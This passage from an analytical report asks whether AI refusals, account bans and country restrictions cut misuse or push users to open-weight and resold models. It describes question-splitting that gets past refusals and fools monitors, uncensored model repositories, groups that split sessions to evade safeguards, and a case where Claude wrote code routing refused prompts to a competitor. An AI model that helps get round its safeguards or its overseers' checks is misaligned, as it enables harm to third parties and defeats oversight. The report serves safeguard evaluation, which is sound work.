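|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 50.6 |
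| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 67.3 | 65.6 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 70.7 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 82.0 |
| o3-mini | 77.7 | 86.1 | 82.0 |

Splitting a harmful question into innocent-looking parts made the most difference against GPT-5, which refused almost every direct question but answered 48% of the parts. Against models that refused less often, ordinary jailbreaks worked about as well as splitting or better. Splitting may therefore become an attacker's best remaining option when a vendor trains its model to recognise openly harmful requests.

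The rise from 1.3% to 50.6% exaggerates how much GPT-5 helped. Refusals count as wrong answers, so the score from asking GPT-5 directly is lower than guessing would give. Brown and colleagues define uplift as the attacker's score minus the weak model's score alone, which was little better than chance. If each question had four options, chance would be 25% and the uplift from GPT-5 would be about 26 percentage points. That is still a large gain from a model that refuses the same questions when asked directly. The gain seems to come from the strong model's knowledge, because splitting questions reduced accuracy when a strong model was willing to answer them whole.

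The test had only fifty multiple-choice questions, and its answer key was whatever the strong models agreed on. Choosing the right option is also much easier than carrying out a dangerous project. The results are good evidence that refusing to answer a question doesn't keep the answer from a determined user, but they are little evidence of how often such users would cause harm.

Splitting a task also makes it harder to detect. The study scored detectors on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A standard safeguard classifier that read one request at a time scored 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on split tasks. Training it on examples of both raised the scores to 0.89 and 0.76. The researchers also built a monitor that stores up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests and judges them together. With a larger model as the judge, this raised the score on split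 tasks from 0.71 to 0.86. An attacker who anticipated the monitor could still make it raise many false alarms.

The monitor works only if the vendor can link the requests to one person. A user who split the requests among several vendors would leave each with only part of the history, so switching can weaken monitoring even when every vendor does it well.

In an appendix, Brown and colleagues say they think safeguards would still matter if open-weight models became as capable as hosted ones, partly because a hosted service offers more than the model itself. An attacker whose own computer produces one token (a word or piece of a word) per second would gain a lot from a vendor that runs the same model at 100 tokens per second. The vendor may also connect its model to tools, private data or a longer memory. And two models of similar overall ability can have different strengths, so an attacker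 could use an unguarded model for its knowledge and a guarded one for long chains of reasoning.

These are arguments rather than experimental results. The one about speed applies to an attacker with a laptop, but much less to a group that can rent data-centre chips.

### How far behind the substitutes are

Evaluators usually express the capability gap as the time since a closed model first performed as well as today's best open-weight model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* does this by matching models on hacking tests. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's counterpart to AISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), does the same for overall and cyber abilities. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI also tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, another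 Chinese model.

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) bases its estimate on Epoch's separate index for cyber abilities. The most recent figures are in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which counts the days open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores.

| Published in 2026 | Open-weight model | Abilities | Time behind closed models |
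|---|---|---|---|
| May, Digital Watch | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | About 8 months |
| May, Epoch AI | Best available since January | Overall | 4 months on average |
| July, CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 months |
| July, CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| July, AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| October, Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| December, Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Overall | 93 days |
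| December, Raschka | Amazon Ergo | Overall | 177 days |

The estimates differ partly because they use different tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on private ones, probably because developers can tune their models to public tests or accidentally train on the questions. GLM-5.2 was almost level with the best American models on public mathematics tests, and its developer, Z.ai, placed its coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But on a programming benchmark that CAISI keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 42% against 61% for Opus 4.8, and CAISI judged it significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6. Users who choose a substitute from its published scores may find it weaker than they expected on unfamiliar work.

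It isn't clear whether the gap is closing. AISI measured a gap of six to ten months on cyber tasks for most of 2025, and four to seven months in July 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an estimate for the overall gap of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from November 2026, suggests that tighter limits on chips and distillation could widen the gap for Chinese models to nine months.

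A model that is only a few months behind can also be much less capable. Tom's Hardware cites an index on which Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47, yet Raschka puts the Kimi model only 93 days behind. These findings can both be true because the lag is the time since a closed model first reached Kimi's level, and closed models may have improved a great deal since then. For someone who needs the latest abilities, the difference in scores matters more than the lag.

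#### Cyber abilities

The government tests show which abilities the substitutes lack. AISI used 70 short tasks and several cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. One range required a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that range, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. AISI thinks its figures slightly underestimate the open models because it didn't try to optimise their performance.

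The open-weight models were also much cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt at the range cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Switching may therefore save users money on tasks the substitute can do.

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3, a stronger model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI was about to release with open weights. On the same range, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. The range has no active defenders, so completing the attack doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

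The difference was larger when the evaluators gave each model a known flaw in the engine that runs web code in Chrome and asked for an exploit. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. The leading models achieved it in 20 of 41 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. Kimi K3 could do many of the easier steps, but it would not have been a workable substitute for anyone who needed arbitrary code execution.

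The evaluators had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. The public gets those models with the safeguards on, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting the offensive work. Kimi K3, though weaker, might therefore be more useful to an attacker who can't get past a closed model's filters.

#### Biology

CAISI measured how readily GLM-5.2 answers sensitive biological questions, but not whether the answers were right. GLM-5.2 answered more of them than the American models did, and in more detail. A user refused by an American model would therefore get more answers from GLM-5.2, but they might be wrong or useless. The cyber estimates can't be used to judge the quality of these answers, because AISI warns against applying them to other abilities.

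By late 2025, the best systems were up to 90% better than human experts at helping to troubleshoot laboratory experiments, according to AISI, which suggests that this ability is valuable. Developers of open-weight models can remove hazardous material from the training data so that a model never learns it. In October 2026, AISI reported that this works for open-weight protein models and affects only the intended abilities, but that further training may reverse it. Removing this material therefore makes the models worse substitutes for users who take them as they are, but perhaps not for those who know how to retrain them.

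### Models with their safeguards removed

Users can download copies of open-weight models from which other people have already removed the trained refusals. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) searched Hugging Face for such models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It found 12,360 repositories, or pages of downloadable files: 3,471 originals (models from which someone had deliberately removed the safety behaviour), 8,164 compressed copies that are easier to run on ordinary computers, 547 blends of several models, and 178 malicious datasets. Several repositories may hold the same model.

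People published about 89 originals a month until late 2025, when a new tool let users remove a model's refusals with a single command. In the four and a half months after the tool's release, they published about 338 a month. Deleting an original does little, because other accounts will usually have copied it. But three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, and one of them has since disappeared from Hugging Face, so Hugging Face, which hosts the files, may have more influence over their spread than the total suggests.

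An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), counted 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face. That is over three times as many as the originals in the later audit, probably because the two studies used different criteria for what to count. The 11,598 models averaged 15,461 downloads each, but one person or automated system can download the same files many times, so this figure doesn't measure how many people downloaded them.

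Most of these models are probably much weaker than the ones in the table of capability gaps. In 10a Labs' audit, 41% of entries had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, a size that fits on a laptop or a home graphics card. According to Epoch AI, models that run on consumer hardware take up to a year to match the frontier. A person limited to a home computer may therefore wait longer for a given capability than someone who can run the best open-weight models.

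Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the largest models need so much computing power and expertise that mainly well-resourced groups could misuse them. Z.ai co-wrote the framework and has an interest in that conclusion. The requirements are real, but renting access reduces them. 10a Labs describes a commercial service that sells hosted uncensored models from $0.20 per million input tokens, so its customers need no special hardware. The service's cheapest models are smaller than the leading open-weight models, so the best unguarded substitute is usually not the most convenient one.

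### The argument over withholding Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. Anthropic withheld Mythos from general release, and people disagreed about whether this was worthwhile. In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the debate no longer mattered much.

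Uren notes that routine hacking doesn't require the best model. He describes a poorly skilled hacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies, often giving only vague instructions. By June, Uren says, the hacker could have automated as much of the work with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model running on his own computer. The commercial models' safeguards had barely slowed him. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged only one policy breach and Opus 4.5 only nine, because a legitimate security test can involve the same requests as a crime. Uren concludes that governments should prepare for a time when everyone can run a model as good as Mythos on their own computer, and should strengthen defences instead of trying to keep such models from criminals.

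The case is strong evidence about the kind of hacking it describes, but Mythos was controversial for abilities well beyond that. Uren notes that an earlier Kimi model was worse than its closed rivals at finding and exploiting flaws, and that open-weight models couldn't yet run fully automated campaigns. A month later, the joint test of Kimi K3 found the same weakness, with no complete takeovers in 41 cases. The debate was therefore not yet moot in June, because users who were refused still had no open-weight model that matched Mythos at the hardest work.

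The closed model GPT-5.5 was a nearer substitute for Mythos Preview. In CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5 solved 70.5% of difficult hacking challenges, and Mythos Preview solved 65.6%. GPT-5.5 did worse at building exploits, scoring 40.7% to Mythos Preview's 57.2%. CAISI switched off GPT-5.5's safeguards for these tests, but OpenAI had released the model to the public with safeguards on. The effect of Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos therefore depended partly on how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

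Later results narrowed the remaining gap. In October, Epoch AI found that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 could turn security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users into working attacks. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, and the victim had to click only once. This is an example of an open-weight model producing complete attacks on a major browser, though it isn't directly comparable to the Chrome test, which used different software.

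Barry puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from October, that means March or April, about when Mythos Preview appeared, so GLM-5.3 may or may not have reached Mythos Preview's level. Either way, for about half a year Anthropic's decision seems to have kept the most advanced abilities from people who could use only open-weight models. AISI describes such a gap as time for defenders to prepare. As in the earlier example with 1,000 flaws, the benefit depends on how much defenders repaired before the substitutes caught up.

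### Whether refused users would move

Laboratory tests examine what happens after a user has decided to switch. Brown and colleagues assume an attacker who has both a guarded and an unguarded model ready to use. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on cloud servers with data-centre chips and checked that the installation worked. Such tests can show what a well-equipped user would get from the substitute, but they don't measure how many people would give up before installing it.

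Some evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that convenience affects this decision. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend uncensored models, and classified a quarter of them as openly malicious. People were creating about 30 a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, months before the surge in new uncensored models and around the same time as improvements to Ollama, a program that makes it easy to run models locally. The documentation for 43% of the applications mentions Ollama. This fits the prediction that the ease of switching matters as well as the quality of the substitute. But the audit doesn't show whether a commercial vendor had ever refused the people who built these applications.

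The hacker in Uren's account had little reason to switch models, because the commercial ones did almost everything he asked. With stricter safeguards, he might have stopped or switched to an open-weight model. Researchers could study that choice safely by having a model refuse to help volunteers with a harmless but demanding task, then recording who gives up, who rewords the request and who tries another model. The volunteers wouldn't have a criminal's motives, so the result would probably underestimate how many determined attackers would switch.

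## What banned users did next, according to AI companies' misuse reports

Anthropic and OpenAI publish regular reports on accounts they have closed for misuse. In a few cases, their investigators could track what a user did after a refusal or ban.

### How investigators build a case

Many investigations start with an automated alert. In May 2026, for example, an Anthropic classifier blocked a request for help with a virology grant application, and staff then looked into who had sent it. Other cases start with an outside tip. Investigators rarely learn much from a single request, because translating a text or fixing some code is usually innocent. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) therefore describes looking for patterns in a user's activity over time.

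Next, the staff try to work out which accounts belong together and who runs them. Anthropic connected about 70 fake news sites to one account because the sites shared hosting. Users often reveal who they are. Three Iranian propaganda operations hid their location with foreign phone numbers and VPNs (services that disguise where a user is), but then told Claude their institutions and roles.

The company then bans the accounts and adjusts its detection systems to recognise the same behaviour if it reappears. After that, it can see little of what the users do. It learns about their next steps from users it catches returning, plans and documents they uploaded before the ban, other companies, and public evidence of their activity.

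### What 832 banned accounts can tell

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) analyses the 832 accounts mentioned earlier, which Anthropic banned for cyber misuse. Staff chose them from the accounts banned that year because they had enough detail to classify the attackers' methods. The longer analysis, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), matched this activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public database of attack techniques. Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* (2026) reports a total of 13,873 recorded actions, covering 482 techniques.

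Most of the accounts, 560 (67.3%), used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it to move through a network they had already entered. The share of accounts Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the next six. Anthropic takes this as evidence that AI is making attackers more dangerous. Changes in detection could also explain part of the rise, and elaborate attacks may be more likely to leave enough detail to be included in the sample.

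The number of techniques attackers used was a poor guide to their skill. The least skilled used about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic thinks a more lasting sign of danger is the software that attackers build around a model to let it carry out several stages of an attack with little human input. Such software could also make switching vendors easier if its owner can connect it to another model. For instance, an activist who attacked European political parties already had a framework that checked findings from different AI models.

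Anthropic doesn't report in its summary how many of the 832 account holders opened new accounts or moved to another vendor, so the evidence on what banned users did next comes from individual cases.

### After a refusal

Many users responded to a refusal by asking again in a different way. According to Anthropic, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but its safeguards were less consistent when the developer split the work into smaller tasks. In another case, Claude refused to produce a weekly report on suppressing unrest in China. The user tried again and got guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for the authorities to control.

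Sometimes a refusal changed what the user produced. A Russian-run propaganda operation in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operation attributed its claims to anonymous sources instead. It kept producing propaganda but dropped the request that most endangered those people.

#### The campaign against Japan's prime minister

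OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) contains the clearest example of an operation that went ahead after a refusal. In mid-October 2025, a user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia and who soon became prime minister. The user's existing six-part plan included spreading negative comments about her, sending politicians complaints from people posing as foreign residents, and accusing her of far-right sympathies. ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan, and the user stopped sending requests for a while.

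At the end of October, the user came back and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on the same campaign. The report covered five topics and broadly followed the earlier plan, although it didn't mention Inner Mongolia. According to the report, the operation had launched several hashtags. OpenAI searched for them and found one of them on X, Pixiv and Blogspot from late October onwards, alongside memes attacking Takaichi. The memes didn't appear to come from OpenAI's models.

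The refusal didn't stop the campaign, but it isn't clear what replaced ChatGPT's help. The user's other reports mentioned locally run AI models, including the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek and Qwen. An account on Pixiv labelled four of the five cartoons it posted as AI-generated. But the user also described 300 people working on influence operations in one province. An organisation with that many staff and a detailed plan may not have needed another model to finish planning. If so, the advice ChatGPT withheld would have helped it little.

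Hardly anyone saw the material OpenAI found. The YouTube videos had fewer than ten views each, and the most-viewed meme on Pixiv had 108. According to the user, social media platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days. These removals probably limited the campaign more than the refusal did.

#### The avian influenza researcher

A user can also turn to a weaker model from the same vendor. In May 2026, Anthropic found that a researcher outside the United States was using Claude for work on highly pathogenic avian influenza (bird flu). The researcher worked at a credible institution but connected from an unsupported region through rented American servers, using an email account with a randomly generated name. The researcher and Claude exchanged thousands of messages over several weeks.

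The project concerned how the virus adapts to mammals and causes severe disease. Such research can help scientists recognise dangerous natural strains early, but someone could also use it to create a dangerous strain. Anthropic doesn't claim that the researcher intended harm.

Anthropic's classifiers block high-risk biological work of this kind on its stronger models, so all the exchanges took place on its weakest class of models. The researcher used Claude Sonnet 4, then moved to Claude Haiku 4.5 when Anthropic retired Sonnet 4. Anthropic estimates that the uplift was limited and substantially lower than a more capable model would have given. It calls the help primarily clerical, although the help included analysing data and designing studies, which many people would consider part of the research. Anthropic based its estimate on the exchanges and its knowledge of the two models' capabilities,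 and did not measure how much faster the researcher worked with Claude.

In this case, the restriction seems to have left the researcher with a worse tool. It is harder to explain why the researcher accepted it, since less guarded models, including some with open weights, were available elsewhere. The researcher may have found Claude more convenient, or may have also used other models without Anthropic knowing. If other models were used, the total uplift could have been larger than Anthropic estimated.

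### After a ban

#### The life-sciences platform

The virology request that Anthropic blocked in May 2026 led its investigators to the platform, mentioned earlier, that sent some prompts to a competitor. The request concerned a grant application that proposed altering the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that could make it more harmful. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but the work was to take place at a military research institute. Although Anthropic's classifier had blocked every related exchange, the subject and the institute together worried staff enough to investigate further.

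One service had dozens of life-science researchers as users, many of them virologists with links to civilian or military institutions. It routed its traffic through the United States and used an arrangement under which nobody kept the content of conversations. Its developers knew that Claude's refusals annoyed their customers, so they had made the service switch automatically to a competitor's model when Claude refused.

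Anthropic banned the associated accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and informed governments and the other affected AI companies. The operator returned within days. Within weeks, the developers were using ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities, and the researchers kept using Claude through partners that didn't retain their data.

The developers also improved the fallback to a more permissive model. They wrote a test that sent prompts Claude would normally reject to the service, and the test failed if any reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code because the developers described the task as reducing excessive refusals. Meanwhile, the chikungunya research advanced, and Claude helped edit documents describing the results.

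This is strong evidence of displacement, because the developers wrote software specifically to move refused prompts to another vendor. It also shows how an intermediary can remove the effort that might otherwise deter users from switching. The developers set up the fallback once, and the software then chose a vendor for each prompt. A researcher's refused prompts could therefore reach another vendor even if the researcher would never have compared models or opened a second account.

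However, Anthropic does not say how good the competitor's answers were. If they were much worse than Claude's would have been, the restriction still reduced uplift, even though the developers took nearly every refused prompt to another model. The ban seems to have achieved less than the classifier. It interrupted access for only days, while the classifier made the developers send their most sensitive work elsewhere.

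#### Operations that came back or reappeared elsewhere

In 2024, OpenAI banned an influence operation that it called "A2Z". Anthropic later exposed an operation that used Claude, and OpenAI linked it to the same actor. OpenAI presents this as a striking example of hopping between models, but the actor may have used both companies' models all along. In that case, the ban removed one of its tools without causing a move.

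Another operation, "Stop News", returned to OpenAI with new accounts after losing its ChatGPT accounts in 2024. It appeared to come from a Russian marketing company. After returning, it generated far fewer images and used ChatGPT mainly for text, including scripts and prompts for other companies' video tools. OpenAI couldn't tell which tools made the final videos. One video reached 63,300 views, but the operation's main account on X had only 172 followers, so changing tools doesn't seem to have brought it a large regular audience there.

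OpenAI says large scam centres very often respond to disruption by trying to start again with some changes to their behaviour. Some users prepare for a ban. One person in Bangladesh, who generated fake political news, rotated through 29 Claude accounts. Anthropic banned the accounts and said it expected whoever was responsible to try to create more.

#### Mali's surveillance platform

A ban has less effect when the user no longer needs the model. In Mali, a consultant who probably worked with the state intelligence service used Claude to do most of the engineering for a surveillance platform called Lakana 360. The platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards across all three national mobile networks and can produce an intelligence dossier on any phone number. The consultant designed it to avoid Malian rules that require a court order to disclose some of this information.

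Anthropic banned the account of a consultant who had used Claude to help design and develop a software platform for an intelligence service. The ban ended Claude's help but didn't affect the installed system, which the service ran on its own premises with local AI models. Repairs and new features may have become harder, unless the consultant could do the work alone or with another coding model.

Closing an account stops the analysis if the customer sends every intercepted message to the vendor's model, but if the customer uses the model only to write the software, the vendor has to notice before the software is finished. Mali's intelligence service deployed a local model to write dossiers from collected data. The local model did not need to be as good as Claude, because it only had to write usable dossiers, which is a different task from building a national surveillance system.

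#### The weapons group in Yemen

A group in northern Yemen used Claude instead of human software engineers on three guided-weapons programmes. The group ran several copies of Claude at once and gave each a job, such as writing code, reviewing it or doing research. It hid the purpose of the work and split it between sessions to get past the safeguards, which blocked many requests but not all. The group test-fired a rocket and, within hours, was asking Claude to help work out why the test had apparently failed.

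Anthropic says it shut down the whole operation of each weapons-development group in its report by banning every account it could link to the group. However, it also has evidence that the Yemeni group had already built an offline simulation toolkit that doesn't depend on Claude or on standard engineering software. The group could therefore continue at least some of its work after the ban.

The toolkit was only a partial substitute, because a simulator can test a design but can't do the programming and research that the group had assigned to Claude. The ban probably slowed the work if the group had no other capable coding model. Anthropic doesn't report whether the group had one, and it has no evidence that the group ever fielded a working weapon.

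### Using several models at once

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it was increasingly finding banned users who relied on more than one AI model. Its February 2026 report made the same point and said that an operation may use different models at different stages. Sometimes the models have different jobs. A Chinese app studio, for example, used Claude to run thousands of fake dating profiles, a small model from another company to suggest replies for its human workers, and an image model to make pictures. This is not displacement, because the studio hadn't moved a refused task from one model to another.

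Users who already have several models can more easily replace one of them. A Chinese military researcher who was building planning software with Claude had already connected the software to a working model on an internal network when Anthropic banned the researcher's accounts. OpenAI also banned a phishing group that had asked ChatGPT what the group could automate with DeepSeek, but OpenAI couldn't confirm whether the group built anything with DeepSeek.

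Other users prefer a restricted foreign model even though they have domestic alternatives. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups, probably in China, that reached ChatGPT through VPNs. One wrote posts blaming American data centres for higher electricity prices, and the other criticised American tariffs and technology policy. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on a Chinese dissident for the first group but did much of that group's other work.

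OpenAI says it can't determine why these groups chose an American model over a Chinese one. They may have preferred ChatGPT's English or its images, or they may just have been used to it. But they considered the Chinese models inferior or less convenient for at least some of their work. This is evidence that not everyone moves to open-weight models as soon as a vendor makes access difficult, but it doesn't show what the groups did after OpenAI banned them.

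### Sorting the outcomes

An operation counts as stopped if investigators found no sign that it continued, slowed if it lost time or labour, and degraded if the user continued with a weaker model or produced something less harmful. It counts as displaced if the blocked work moved to another model, and unaffected if the harmful activity went on much as before. The best candidate for a stopped operation is a commercial system for profiling social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. In June 2026, Anthropic banned the account that was building the system, which was at a pilot stage, and found no evidence that anyone had used its later stages against real people.

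| Likely outcome | Case | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Profiling system for Iran and the Gulf | The builders may have continued with another model |
| Slowed | Weapons group in Yemen | It may have had another coding model |
| Degraded | Avian influenza researcher | Other vendors' models may have helped too |
| Degraded | Propaganda in the Central African Republic | Someone else may have written the refused accusations |
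| Displaced | Life-sciences platform | Nobody has published the quality of the competitor's answers |
| Displaced | A2Z | The group may have used both vendors before the ban |
| Unaffected | Mali's installed platform | Later repairs and additions may have become harder |
| Unaffected | Campaign against Takaichi | The refusal may have cost some planning time |

Some cases could fit more than one row. The life-sciences platform's developers lost a few days, and its users may have received worse answers. The Takaichi campaign would count as displaced if its operators finished the planning with DeepSeek or Qwen. A vendor can also stop an operation on its own platform without affecting it elsewhere, as happened in Mali.

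The table can't show how common each outcome is. Anthropic says the cases in its September 2026 report aren't typical misuse, and that it chose them as the most notable and novel activity it had identified. Someone who asked for one scam message, was refused and gave up wouldn't qualify, although restrictions may stop such people most often.

### What the companies can't see

The reports leave out people who gave up, which makes restrictions look less effective than they are. They also leave out people who expected Claude or ChatGPT to refuse and went straight to an open-weight model, because those people never had an account for either company to ban. Leaving them out makes restrictions look more effective than they are. Nobody knows which group is larger, so nobody knows in which direction to correct the results.

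Careful users are probably underrepresented in these reports too. Investigators can write a fuller account of someone who uploads internal documents than of someone who sends short, unrelated requests. When a banned user returns unnoticed, the ban still looks like a success. A vendor that got better at recognising returning users would report more failed bans, even if no more people were coming back.

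The evidence also depends heavily on what users told the models. The Takaichi user was preparing status reports, and people may exaggerate their achievements in those. OpenAI acknowledges that it could not prove or disprove every claim. It independently found the hashtags on other platforms, which makes the main claim about that campaign more believable, but it has no similar confirmation that teams in the user's province experimented with DeepSeek and Qwen.

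Both companies have a stake in how readers interpret these cases. WHDH's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* notes that Anthropic published its September report while planning to sell shares to the public, and two days after one of its researchers announced he was resigning over safety. Evidence that its safeguards work would help the company in both situations. OpenAI's June 2026 report concerned campaigns against American data centres and against OpenAI itself, so the company had a direct commercial interest in the subject.

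The findings can still be accurate, and some of them are embarrassing to the companies that published them. Anthropic disclosed that a banned operator returned within days, that Claude wrote code for avoiding Claude's own refusals, and that Mali's platform survived the ban. A company that wanted only to advertise its safeguards could have left these details out, so they deserve more confidence than Anthropic's general statements that it disrupted an operation. Those statements describe the accounts it closed, not necessarily the harm that followed.

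### Little misuse on the most protected models

Anthropic says the misuse cases in its September report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case, which was distillation, involved Fable, its strongest generally available model, or the withheld Mythos models. It also says it found no malicious cyber operations on Fable or Mythos. It cites these models' safeguards, which greatly reduce their ability to do harmful cyber tasks.

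In two cases, users adjusted their choice of model to the safeguards, which supports this explanation. The avian influenza researcher did all the recorded work on weaker models, where Anthropic's biological safeguards were less strict. Staff at Z.ai, the developer of GLM, gave up on distilling Fable's cyber abilities and moved to models they judged less protected.

For Mythos, restricted access is a simpler explanation than the classifiers, because most criminals couldn't reach the model to misuse it. One Russian-speaking hacker tried more than a dozen ways to get into a pre-release Claude model and failed each time. These failed attempts suggest that some criminals want the newest models and that the access restrictions worked in this case. But they are weak evidence of what would happen if Anthropic opened Mythos to everyone and relied on classifiers.

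Fable was publicly available for only part of the nine months the report covers. Investigations can take weeks, so misuse from late in the period might not be in the report. Many attackers may also not have needed Fable. Anthropic says the cyber operations relied on familiar methods and that none depended on something entirely new to defenders. If Opus or Haiku could do the work, a hacker had little reason to try to get past Fable's stronger protections.

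Anthropic may also have missed some misuse, since users who can get past the strongest safeguards are likely to be good at hiding. Anthropic presumably watches its most capable models closely, which makes a large amount of unnoticed misuse less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The classifiers also cover only some dangerous work. One customer of an unauthorised reseller got Claude Opus 5 to draft, in about an hour, a complete grant application for research on the virus family that includes smallpox. The classifiers didn't block it, because the project aimed to weaken a virus, though the same knowledge could help someone preserve or enhance its harmful properties. In two other cases, researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins with little interference. Anthropic had deliberately aimed the classifier at known biological weapons that a novice might try to make, while these researchers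 were working on new compounds with possible medical uses.

Anthropic concludes from these cases that a classifier can't reliably identify a user's intentions in highly technical work, and that trusted access is the only safe way to offer advanced biological abilities. The cases support the first conclusion. Whether trusted access would be enough depends on how well a vendor can verify its users, and the life-sciences platform had already hidden its researchers behind an intermediary.

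Fable and Mythos are nearly absent from the misuse cases, which is reasonable evidence that a vendor can keep some misuse away from its best models. It isn't evidence that total misuse fell, because users could switch to Anthropic's own less protected models. Anthropic could learn more by measuring blocked attempts as a share of each model's use, then checking what the accounts behind those attempts did on its other models over the following days. It should be able to do this for any account whose data it keeps, without knowing anything about rival vendors.

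## Country bans, resold access and copied models

Anthropic refuses to sell access to Claude to people in China, Russia, Iran and other unsupported regions, whatever they plan to do with it. The ban shuts out many skilled and well-funded users, and several of the best open-weight models come from China. Country bans are therefore a hard test of whether a restriction can work when users have alternatives.

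### Refusing companies by who owns them

Anthropic's terms already prohibited use in unsupported regions, but companies based there could still use Claude through subsidiaries registered abroad. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* extended the ban to organisations controlled from unsupported regions, wherever they operate, including any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those regions. Anthropic's reasons were that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or help the intelligence services, and that such companies might use Claude for military purposes or distil it.

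TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) reports that the new rule could affect hundreds of millions in revenue, and says it was the first time a major American AI company had publicly barred customers by ownership. If the revenue estimate is right, many of these companies were buying Claude openly and the rule ended those sales, but the companies may have kept using Claude.

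An ownership rule also works only if the vendor knows who the owners are. Anthropic later found that MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer, had set up a shell company with no obvious link to MiniMax. The shell resold Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but no Chinese ones, not even MiniMax's. Anthropic infers that MiniMax wanted to collect customers' exchanges with the American models as training data.

Over several years, a ban may also improve the substitutes. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China either, and Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) says this spurred the growth of domestic models from companies such as Alibaba and Baidu. But the Chinese government would probably have supported domestic models even if ChatGPT had been available, because it wants control of every layer of AI technology, according to the Select Committee on China's *Select Committee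 Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026).

### The resale market

Chinese users who can't buy Claude from Anthropic can buy it from resellers. WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* describes sellers offering Claude accounts on the shopping site Taobao and the messaging app Telegram. Services called transfer stations buy API access outside China and resell it to customers inside the country. Start-ups and other professional users get a steadier supply this way than they would from a single account.

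This trade is large and fairly open. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* reports that a US congressional investigation found top listings for Claude on Taobao with 50,000 transactions and 7,000 repeat purchases. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, reports that most of the transfer stations' software is free and open source and that their servers are concentrated in Hong Kong and Singapore. One operator, CloseAI, claims Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as clients. It lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary operating expenses, so it evidently expects vendors to keep closing its accounts and has planned for the loss.

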